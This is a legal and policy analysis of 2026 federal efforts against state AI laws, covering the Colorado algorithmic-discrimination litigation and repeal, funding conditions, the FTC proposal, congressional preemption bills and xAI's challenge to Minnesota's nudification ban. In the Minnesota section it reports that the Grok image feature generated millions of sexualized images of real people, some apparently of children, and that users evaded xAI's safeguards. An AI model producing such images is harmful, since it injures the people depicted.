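xAI's fifth claim was that the law was too vague. It asked, for example, how far back "historical discrimination" goes and how many complaints amount to a "credible report" of discrimination. It also objected to the term "reasonable care", although courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases.

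The sixth claim was that the diversity exception violated the Equal Protection Clause by rewarding developers that favored some groups over others. This claim gave the Justice Department a basis for intervening in the case.

### How the Justice Department joined

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join a lawsuit over equal protection if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, signed the certificate. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Domenico ruled that the department met the conditions for joining but did not rule on whether its argument was likely to succeed.

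The department's complaint was much narrower than xAI's. It made only an equal protection claim and did not raise the Commerce Clause or preemption, the two grounds named in Bondi's memo. Jenner & Block noted that the complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on interstate commerce. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* attributed the free-speech argument to both xAI and the department, but only xAI made it.

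The choice was still consistent with the memo, which also covers laws that are "otherwise unlawful". The most likely reason is that the department had a clear right to join the case on equal protection grounds but uncertain standing to bring a Commerce Clause claim. xAI was already making that claim, so the judge could consider it without the department's help.

### The equal protection argument

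The Equal Protection Clause bars states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. When a government treats people differently because of race, courts apply strict scrutiny, as they do to most laws that compel speech. They apply a somewhat less demanding test to distinctions based on sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny when it struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

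Since 1976, the Supreme Court has required proof that the government meant to discriminate, so unequal results alone do not violate the Equal Protection Clause. Legislatures may go further and ban practices with an unjustified disparate impact, as Congress did for employment.

The Justice Department was not arguing that SB 24-205 itself had a disparate impact. It argued that by making companies responsible for disparate impact, Colorado was pushing them to discriminate on purpose. This was the first of its two counts, and the reasoning has four steps:

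1. The law exposed companies to penalties for uneven results even if they had no intention of discriminating. The department said they could face liability based on "statistics alone".
2. AI systems will inevitably produce some differences between groups, so companies would always be at risk.
3. To reduce that risk, companies would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, which means paying attention to race and sex. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
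4. Where places are limited, as in hiring or college admissions, helping one group means rejecting people from another because of their race or sex.

In the retailer's case, 340 of the 1,000 applicants got interviews. To give men and women the same 34% chance without adding interviews, the retailer would interview 136 women instead of 100, and 204 men instead of 240. Thirty-six men would lose interviews, and if the software made the change by treating sex as a factor, they would lose them because of their sex.

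xAI had limited its challenge to the duties of developers, because it said it was not a deployer. The Justice Department also attacked the duties of deployers, such as the retailer, which had to monitor results and correct problems. That made its challenge broader than xAI's in this one respect.

Some earlier decisions support the argument. The Supreme Court has said that a state may not encourage private parties to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do. In 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied strict scrutiny to a Federal Communications Commission hiring rule for broadcasters because it pressured stations to consider race.

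In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black candidates. The city said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, but the Court held that this fear did not justify the decision without strong evidence that the city would have lost. The Court decided the case under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, and left open whether disparate impact rules conflict with the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to answer that question.

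In its second count, the department argued that the law's diversity exception authorized companies to discriminate intentionally in the name of diversity, without the justification that the Constitution requires. In the Justice Department (2026) press release on the case, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the law made AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

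### How Colorado could defend the law

Colorado did not file an answer before the case was put on hold. Its best defense starts with the word "unlawful" in the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination. If the word refers to discrimination that other laws already ban, a statistical gap alone did not violate SB 24-205. Under Title VII, for example, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it.

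The law also required reasonable care rather than equal results. The software company could have met that standard by testing its tool, telling customers about its weaknesses and fixing the ones it found, even if some difference between men and women remained. The law presumed that companies that met the documentation rules had used reasonable care, which further weakens the claim about "statistics alone".

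Colorado could also dispute the third step, in which companies respond by balancing their results. If the résumé tool gives too much weight to gaps in employment, the developer can remove that factor for everyone. The developer would need data on sex to find the problem, but the corrected tool would judge men and women by the same criteria, and some men with employment gaps would benefit too.

Legal scholars had made similar points before the lawsuit. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in a 2022 article on race-aware algorithms that designers can take race into account in many ways, not all of which discriminate against white people. She concluded that courts should ask whether a particular method is discriminatory before they demand a special justification for it.

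Richard Primus of the University of Michigan suggested in 2010 that *Ricci* might depend on New Haven having harmed identifiable people who had already taken the exam. On that reading, a company that corrects its software before anyone applies is legally safer than one that discards results it dislikes. Primus also considered a broader reading that would help the Justice Department, under which any effort to avoid disparate impact is constitutionally suspect.

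The department's theory would also be hard to limit to AI, because Title VII gives employers a similar reason to monitor their outcomes by demographic group. In 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under the federal housing law. It warned that such claims could lead to racial quotas if courts did not limit them, but it addressed that risk by requiring proof that a specific policy had caused the disparity. A judge could have read the same limit into Colorado's law.

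These replies make the first count unlikely to succeed against the whole law, at least before Colorado had enforced it. The department would have had a better case against an enforcement action that punished a company for a gap that had a good explanation. Its concern still had some basis in the law's text, because in fields where courts have said little about disparate impact, a company could not easily know which differences were "unlawful", and a cautious one might have balanced its results.

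The second count had more support in the law's text. Colorado could argue that expanding an applicant pool means recruiting more widely, not choosing whom to hire. But the exception applied to high-risk systems, which by definition help make important decisions, and a system used only to advertise jobs might not have been high-risk. The exception was therefore probably meant to cover more than advertising.

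Despite the exception in Colorado's AI law, a retailer that rejected men because of their sex would still have violated Title VII and the state's older civil rights law. A judge who found the exception unconstitutional might also have struck only the exception and left the law's duties in force, which would have made the law stricter for AI companies.

### Whether this was the Task Force's work

Commentators generally connected the federal filing with the Task Force, but no public document shows that the Task Force prepared it. The department's press release does not mention the Task Force. It quotes Dhillon, who runs the Civil Rights Division, and Brett Shumate, who runs the Civil Division. Bondi's memo put the Civil Division on the Task Force, but not the Civil Rights Division.

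Barnes & Thornburg described the intervention as consistent with the order that established the Task Force, and noted that the federal complaint cites the order's policy on AI. Jenner & Block wrote that the intervention "could well be" a product of the order. Both firms inferred the connection from the filing's content.

Blanche's role does not settle the question either. He chaired the Task Force as acting attorney general, but the Civil Rights Act requires the attorney general to certify these cases, so he would have signed the certificate no matter who prepared it.

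The Civil Rights Division also had its own reason to get involved. In April 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact liability as far as the law allowed, and the Colorado complaint fits that campaign at least as well as the one against state AI laws. The two efforts most likely overlapped. The filing clearly carried out the order's policy, but it is weak evidence of what the Task Force had done.

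Whether the Task Force or another part of the department made the filing could matter for the order's grant conditions, which can apply to laws that the Task Force has challenged. Colorado could have argued that a filing by another part of the department did not count.

### The order of April 27

xAI and Weiser agreed to pause the case on the day the department joined it. They filed a joint motion, and the United States then filed another version that included it as a party. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the second motion on April 27 and denied the first as moot.

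His order did three things:

- It barred Weiser from starting enforcement, including investigations, over violations of SB 24-205 that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. The same applies to any law passed in the 2026 session to replace or amend SB 24-205.
- It gave xAI 28 days to request that injunction, counted from the day Colorado finally adopts rules to implement SB 24-205 or its replacement. xAI may also amend its complaint by then if necessary.
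- It canceled a scheduling conference set for June 16 and suspended the other deadlines until the court rules on the injunction.

Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, use the court's time efficiently, and harm neither xAI nor anyone outside the case. He did not consider whether xAI or the Justice Department was likely to win, so the order was not a preliminary injunction. It stopped enforcement because both sides had agreed to that, and it did not change the law's effective date.

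It is less clear whom the order protects. Jenner & Block reads the agreement as covering only xAI. But the text bars enforcement over "alleged violations" without naming a company, so other businesses could argue that it protects them too. Under that broader reading, a lawsuit filed by only one company would temporarily protect every company in Colorado.

### What replaced the law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new law, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, replaces the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with rules on notice, correction and human review. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) compares with the old law as follows:

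| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Diversity exception | Yes | No |
| Risk policies and yearly impact assessments | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Developers' disclosures | To deployers, the public and the attorney general | To deployers |
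| People who receive an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a violation | No guaranteed period | Usually 60 days, under a provision that expires in 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new law covers most of the same kinds of decisions but drops legal services. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The résumé tool would qualify because the retailer uses its rankings to choose whom to interview.

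The retailer would have to tell applicants about the tool in advance, which it could do with a prominent public notice. After rejecting an applicant, it would have 30 days to explain what part the tool had played. The applicant could ask for a review by someone with the training and authority to overturn the decision. That person would have to look at the relevant evidence and could not default to the tool's ranking.

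If an AI system discriminates, SB 26-189 also requires courts to divide fault between its developer and its deployer under existing discrimination law. A developer is not responsible for uses it did not intend or advertise. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

Colorado therefore removed both parts of the law that the Justice Department had challenged: the duty to prevent disparate impact and the diversity exception. An applicant can still bring a claim for AI discrimination under the state's older civil rights law, and complying with SB 26-189 is no defense.

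The new law is also a smaller problem for xAI because it excludes general chatbots whose makers do not market them for consequential decisions and have a policy against using them that way. xAI's consumer terms already contain a similar ban. Its business products could still be covered if the company sells them for decisions about jobs or loans.

Most of SB 26-189, including the repeal of the old provisions, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, that left SB 24-205 in effect from its start date of June 30, 2026, through the end of the year. Only Weiser could enforce it, and the April 27 order barred him from doing so, at least against xAI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old law "never implemented".

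### Whether federal pressure caused the repeal

Colorado's leaders had been trying to change the law almost since it passed, and much of the evidence for this comes from xAI's own complaint. The Justice Department therefore may not deserve credit for the law's replacement, though Polis signed it 20 days after the department joined the lawsuit on April 24.

When Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, he expressed reservations about regulating results regardless of intent and urged legislators to reconsider that approach before the law took effect. The following month, he joined Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, in promising to revise it. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and other leading Democrats asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser called the law "really problematic" that August.

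At a special session the same month, legislators considered a replacement that would have repealed most of the law and kept some transparency rules, but they could agree only on the delay to June 30. Polis convened a working group in October 2025, two months before Trump signed the order. On March 17, 2026, the group published a draft that removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

That draft is the best evidence against the claim that the lawsuit caused the repeal. It appeared three weeks before xAI sued and five weeks before the department intervened, and it already contained the most important change in SB 26-189. The parties also expected a new law when they agreed to the pause, since the April 27 order refers to legislation that might replace SB 24-205.

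The federal government may still have influenced the timing. Colorado legislators had failed to agree on a replacement in 2025 and had not introduced a bill with 16 days left in the 2026 session, the local outlet Rocky Mountain Voice reported. The lawsuit gave them another reason to finish. Trump's order had also threatened the state's federal funding since December, before the working group published its draft.

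But legislators already had a strong reason to act before the session ended in mid-May, because the old law was due to take effect on June 30. The April 27 order stopped enforcement, which arguably made their task less urgent, but they passed the bill anyway. Rodriguez sponsored the replacement too, along with several Republicans. In March he had told Axios Denver that the working group had kept the law's framework and was trying to keep its important parts, according to Rocky Mountain Voice.

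On this evidence, federal pressure may have helped Colorado finish a repeal that its own leaders already wanted, but it did not produce the idea or the main terms. The case for federal influence would be stronger if legislators had said publicly that the lawsuit changed their votes, but no such statement has emerged.

### The case after the repeal

As of November 16, 2026, the lawsuit was still open, and the docket showed no request for a preliminary injunction, no answer from Colorado and no ruling on the constitutional claims. The only activity after April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

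The next step depends on Weiser's rules for SB 26-189. His office filed a first draft on August 11 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also cover a separate Colorado law on chatbots. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules, while the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year to comply.

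In the Chamber's letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that companies had only an informal promise from Weiser's office to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That promise suggests that Weiser, like Jenner & Block, does not think the April 27 order protects every company. If the order did, he could not yet enforce the new law against anyone.

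Weiser must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027. If he adopts them that day, xAI will have until January 29 to ask for an injunction. It would probably have to amend its complaint first, because most of its arguments concern duties that the new law does not contain. It could still object to the required disclosures as compelled speech.

Both of the Justice Department's counts concern provisions that Colorado is repealing, so the state could ask the judge to dismiss the counts as moot. To stay in the case, the department would need an equal protection argument against rules on notices, data correction and human review, which do not require companies to change their results for any group. The administration still used the old law as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned it, two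 months after Polis had signed the repeal.

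## March to July 2026: funding conditions, agency action and bills in Congress

A new federal statute or a regulation authorized by Congress would give the Task Force the preemption argument it lacked. Withholding federal money would make a lawsuit unnecessary if a state repealed its law to keep a grant, but it would not give the Justice Department an argument to use in court. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute, neither commission named in the order had finished its task, and no state appeared to have lost money over its AI laws.

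### The broadband money

The order's condition on broadband money applies to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which states do not need for building networks. In 2025, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, rewrote the program's rules. Construction spending then fell sharply, and the leftover money rose to over $20 billion, according to *New BEAD* on POTs and PANs, a consultant's blog on broadband.

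States had expected to spend their leftover money on helping people get online, among other things. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, NTIA withdrew its approval for all such uses in June 2025, including for projects already underway. States were therefore already unable to spend the money that the order threatened.

Some feared that the administration would take the money back altogether. Before the March deadline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the states would keep the roughly $21 billion, as the 2021 law behind BEAD provides, according to StreamingMeme's *Lutnick agrees to follow statute on BEAD non-deployment funds*. About 160 state legislators from both parties wrote to Lutnick and NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, asking them to release the money, Telecompetitor reported.

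NTIA was supposed to issue guidance by March 11 on how states could use the funds and which states might be ineligible. On March 6 Roth announced a delay. She said the agency needed more time to review comments and wanted to hear again from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). She also could not apply the AI condition without the Commerce evaluation, which the department had not published.

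Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reported that by about September NTIA had approved every state's and territory's final plan for building networks, but the use of the leftover money was still undecided. NTIA has said states can use it to reach homes and businesses that the first round of grants missed. POTs and PANs doubted that many such places exist and suspected that this was a way to put off the larger decision for several more years.

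The condition could still have influenced legislators without taking effect. A state considering an AI bill in 2026 could not find out whether the bill would cost it broadband money, because there was no federal list to check it against. Cautious legislators might have dropped bills for that reason, leaving little public record.

### Constitutional limits on the condition

Congress may attach conditions to money it offers the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but it also set limits on such conditions. States must know the condition when they accept the money, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the program. It cannot require states to violate the Constitution or put so much financial pressure on them that they have no real choice.

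In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had put too much pressure on states by threatening to withhold all Medicaid money from those that refused to expand the program. That money could exceed 10% of a state's budget. The BEAD threat is much smaller. An even split of $21 billion among the 56 states and territories in the program would be $375 million each. For a state that spends $50 billion a year, that is a one-time amount equal to 0.75% of its annual budget. Actual shares vary widely, but few states could argue that the threat left them no choice.

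States have a better argument that their AI laws have little to do with BEAD's purpose. Someone quoted in another report on longform.social expected the most interesting legal question to be how the Commerce Department would connect the two. The order addresses this by directing the department to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws undermines the networks that BEAD pays for. The connection is weak, since a rural household's internet service doesn't depend on whether the state regulates hiring software.

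The most serious objection is that Congress never imposed this condition. Congress has the power to put conditions on federal money, and an agency can add only those that a statute allows. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized it to do so. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention AI regulation, and the Senate removed Cruz's proposed BEAD condition in 2025.

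Commerce would argue that the 2021 law gives NTIA some discretion over how states use leftover funds. That discretion is a reasonable basis for rejecting a wasteful project, but a much weaker one for excluding a state because of an unrelated law, especially after Lutnick said the money belongs with the states. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a court might find that federal law does not allow the condition at all.

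No judge has had to decide the question, because NTIA has not denied any state money on this ground. A state that sued over the order alone would risk having its case dismissed as premature. The delay has therefore left the threat to state funding in place without a court ruling on it.

### The FTC's proposal on "ideology" in AI

The FTC voted 2–0 to issue its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, 16 weeks late. This is the federal proposal on "ideology" in AI that Sequeira covered for the news service Stateline that month. It was open for public comment until July 31.

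The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them.
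4. A company has no defense if it did so to comply with a state law.
5. Federal law therefore impliedly preempts a state law to the extent that it requires such deception.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would not treat false answers caused by technical limits as deception, though a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. A company could also steer its system if it told customers prominently and kept telling them, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

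The proposal cites Colorado as its main example of a state forcing ideological bias into AI models. It points to SB 24-205, an algorithmic discrimination law that Colorado had already replaced with SB 26-189. The FTC knew about the replacement and said that "the new version poses many of the same concerns", according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The agency objected to the new law's liability provisions, which it said would press developers to alter their models' outputs.

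That objection is hard to reconcile with SB 26-189, which relies on Colorado's older anti-discrimination law and adds no separate duty to prevent discrimination. If this pressure on developers amounts to forced deception, so does much of ordinary discrimination law, including the federal ban on job discrimination.

The fifth step of the argument is the weakest. Suppose a company changes its résumé-ranking tool to select women at a rate closer to that of men. If the company still advertises the tool as ranking candidates only by merit, it may be deceiving the employers who buy it. But Colorado does not require the company to hide the change, so the company can announce it and obey both laws. And if the change removed a factor that had nothing to do with job performance, the tool would be more accurate.

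As a fallback, the FTC could argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 even where a company can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests that laws like Colorado's might do this by pressing developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes hidden steering more likely. A court would have to accept that Congress meant its ban on deceptive business practices to displace state laws that merely create a temptation to deceive.

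Opponents also object on free-speech grounds. In a joint comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that this judgment would be based on viewpoint. It also said the proposal exceeds the commission's powers and cannot preempt state laws. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The day after the proposal's release, Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption had doubts.

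The proposal is also hard to reconcile with xAI's case against Colorado, which the Justice Department joined. xAI argued that its choices in training Grok express a point of view. If courts agree, the government will have trouble punishing a developer whose choices express a different view.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Either way, it could test its theory by suing an AI company over changes the company made to comply with a state law. Meanwhile, Arnold & Porter was telling companies to expect to follow SB 26-189 from January 2027.

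The FCC's assignment was potentially more powerful, because a valid federal disclosure standard could have displaced parts of California's and New York's laws on frontier developers. But its deadline depended on the Commerce evaluation and so never arrived, and the commission does not appear to have opened the proceeding anyway. Any standard would also face the objection that Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, not over software development.

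### The White House recommendations and the June draft

Only Congress could avoid these doubts about authority. In March 2026, Trump released the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. They asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and in particular to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. They would have let states keep their general laws on matters such as protecting children. The recommendations had no legal force, and Congress still had to write a bill.

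On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The two had not yet introduced it as a bill and described it as the start of a conversation. It combined a federal safety law for frontier developers with a temporary limit on the states, and it borrowed most of its safety rules from them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the laws in California, New York and Illinois:

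| Subject | June draft | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $50 million for any frontier developer; the heaviest duties apply only to large ones | None for basic duties; $500 million for the heaviest |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and review it at least once a year | Largely the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California: the same; New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
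| Outside audits | First within a year, then every six months, by a federally licensed auditor | Illinois: yearly; California and New York: none |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | California: $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois: $3 million for later violations |

The audits were the biggest addition. An auditor would check whether the company had followed the law and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The company would have to hand over unredacted documents, though it could set reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that studies AI safety, could order extra audits after a serious incident.

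In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. It would not have affected general laws, such as those on fraud, or laws on what happens after a model's release, including how the company offers it and how customers use it. The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025.

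The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois law most. For other laws, it would be harder to separate rules about developing a model from rules about offering a product. A state can require a chatbot company to show users a warning, which concerns how the company offers its product. But if the state requires answers that the company can produce only by retraining the model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulates development.

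The draft would have helped the Task Force less than its scope suggests. It would have provided an express basis for preempting the frontier laws, which the Justice Department had not challenged. But it expressly preserved state laws on the use of AI, so much of Colorado's law, which mostly governs the use of AI in decisions about people, would probably have survived. Colorado could also have cited the draft as proof that Congress did not want to displace such laws.

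### The FRONTIER Act

Some safety advocates thought the draft gave up too much state authority for too little federal protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted one group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption clause.

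Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It keeps the requirements that the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Those reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. One sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, said that a company's spending on AI research and development would help determine whether the bill covers it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

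The sponsors say the bill would give states a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, which are the subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state would have more reason than under the June draft to think that its other rules on AI development would survive.

The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a way to report violations matters to the bargain with the states because California's law already protects whistleblowers.

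The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Trading preemption for safety rules

Supporters of preemption needed something to offer its opponents. Child safety was an obvious choice because state officials in both parties had fought the 2025 moratorium partly to protect their child safety laws. Senator Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broad bill that would combine new protections for children with preemption of some state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum also counted at least five separate chatbot bills introduced in Congress, so those who cared mainly about children did not have to accept preemption to get a vote on child safety.

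The most important Senate talks were about a different exchange, in which Congress would preempt state laws in return for federal control over the most dangerous models. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

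This proposal went well beyond the House bill, which relies mainly on disclosure and audits. It also gave Democrats a stronger reason to accept preemption, because the federal government would gain a power that no state had claimed. The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Cruz canceled a committee vote on this bill planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that without an agreement the committee could act only in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

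None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations | Override unduly burdensome AI laws | Advice to Congress, not a bill |
| Great American AI Act | Suspend laws on model development for three years | Unintroduced draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Replace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and reports | In House committee |
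| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Override state AI laws, scope unpublished | Talks stalled in late September |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Override some AI laws and add protections for children | Not enacted |

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

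## July to September 2026: the filing against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification"

The Justice Department's second court filing over a state AI law was much more cautious than its first. In Colorado, the department had joined xAI's lawsuit with a claim of its own. In Minnesota, xAI sued to block HF 1606, a law against AI tools that make realistic fake nudes of real people. Three weeks later, on August 18, 2026, the department filed only a statement of interest, which gave the federal judge its views on the law but did not ask for an injunction. The trial judge refused to block the law on September 4, but an appeals court put it on hold on October 2.

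### What the law bans

HF 1606 was the first state law to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. Unlike most deepfake laws, it applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software and lets users "nudify" pictures or videos with it.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the law's two-part definition of "nudify." The new image must show an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and it must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law uses an older state statute's definition of "intimate part," which includes the breast and the inner thigh.

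The owner of an AI image generator breaks the law if someone uploads a photo of a coworker in a business suit and the software returns a realistic picture of her undressed. This is true even if the owner forbids such requests and did not know about this one. It is also true if she uploaded the photo herself, because the law has no exception for consent. An obvious cartoon would be legal, since nobody would think it showed her real body. A company could also let her change the background of a photo that already shows her in a swimsuit, because the new image would expose nothing that the original covered.

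The law exempts software that requires a human creator to apply substantial technical or artistic skill and to control the result, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House. A skilled editor can therefore still make the same picture by hand in a program such as Photoshop without exposing the program's owner to liability under the law.

People harmed by a violation can sue for damages. The state attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

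### The vote and the Grok episode

The House passed the bill 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1.

Three women had testified for the bill in February. A man they all knew had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account.

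Eighteen months later, in December 2025, xAI launched a feature that let people edit photos with Grok on the social network X, and the resulting episode made it the best-known company in the debate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk before, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The category "sexualized" may not match the law's definition, so the estimate doesn't show how many violations there would have been under HF 1606. But a Minnesota House committee received the same figures in March, before the vote.

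Victims have also sued. Five children brought a class action against xAI, two Arkansas families filed suits over images of their daughters, and a British member of Parliament sued over fake images of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the state's brief.

### What xAI claimed

xAI sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison in federal court on Monday, July 27, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Raw Story dates the lawsuit itself to July 29, apparently by confusing it with that request. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *Order*, gives July 29 as the date of the motion, and the bill's House author had already issued a statement about the lawsuit on July 28.

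The company argued that HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. It did not dispute that Minnesota may ban the distribution of AI-generated nudes of real people without their consent, Fortune reported. Its complaint was that the state had gone much further:

- The law covers images that contain no nudity in the ordinary sense, such as men without shirts.
- It has no exceptions for consent or for images with political, artistic, medical or news value.
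- It makes a company liable for what users manage to create, even if the company forbids such images and tries to block them.
- It bans the creation of an image, although the main harm comes from spreading it.

xAI's examples included an AI-generated picture of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also said that Minnesota's older deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act were less restrictive ways to protect people.

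To show that it enforces its own rules, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. These numbers support Minnesota's case at least as much as xAI's, because they suggest that many people were getting past the company's safeguards.

### Facial challenges and overbreadth

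xAI mainly brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to invalidate a law as a whole. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues only that the state may not use the law against it in particular circumstances. A facial challenge is harder to win. In most areas of law, the challenger has to show that the law would be invalid in every case or that it has no plainly legitimate uses.

Courts relax this rule for free speech through the overbreadth doctrine. A judge can strike down a law if it is unconstitutional in a substantial number of situations compared with those where it is legitimate. A challenger can also rely on the rights of people who are not in court, because those people may give up lawful speech rather than risk a penalty, and so may never sue.

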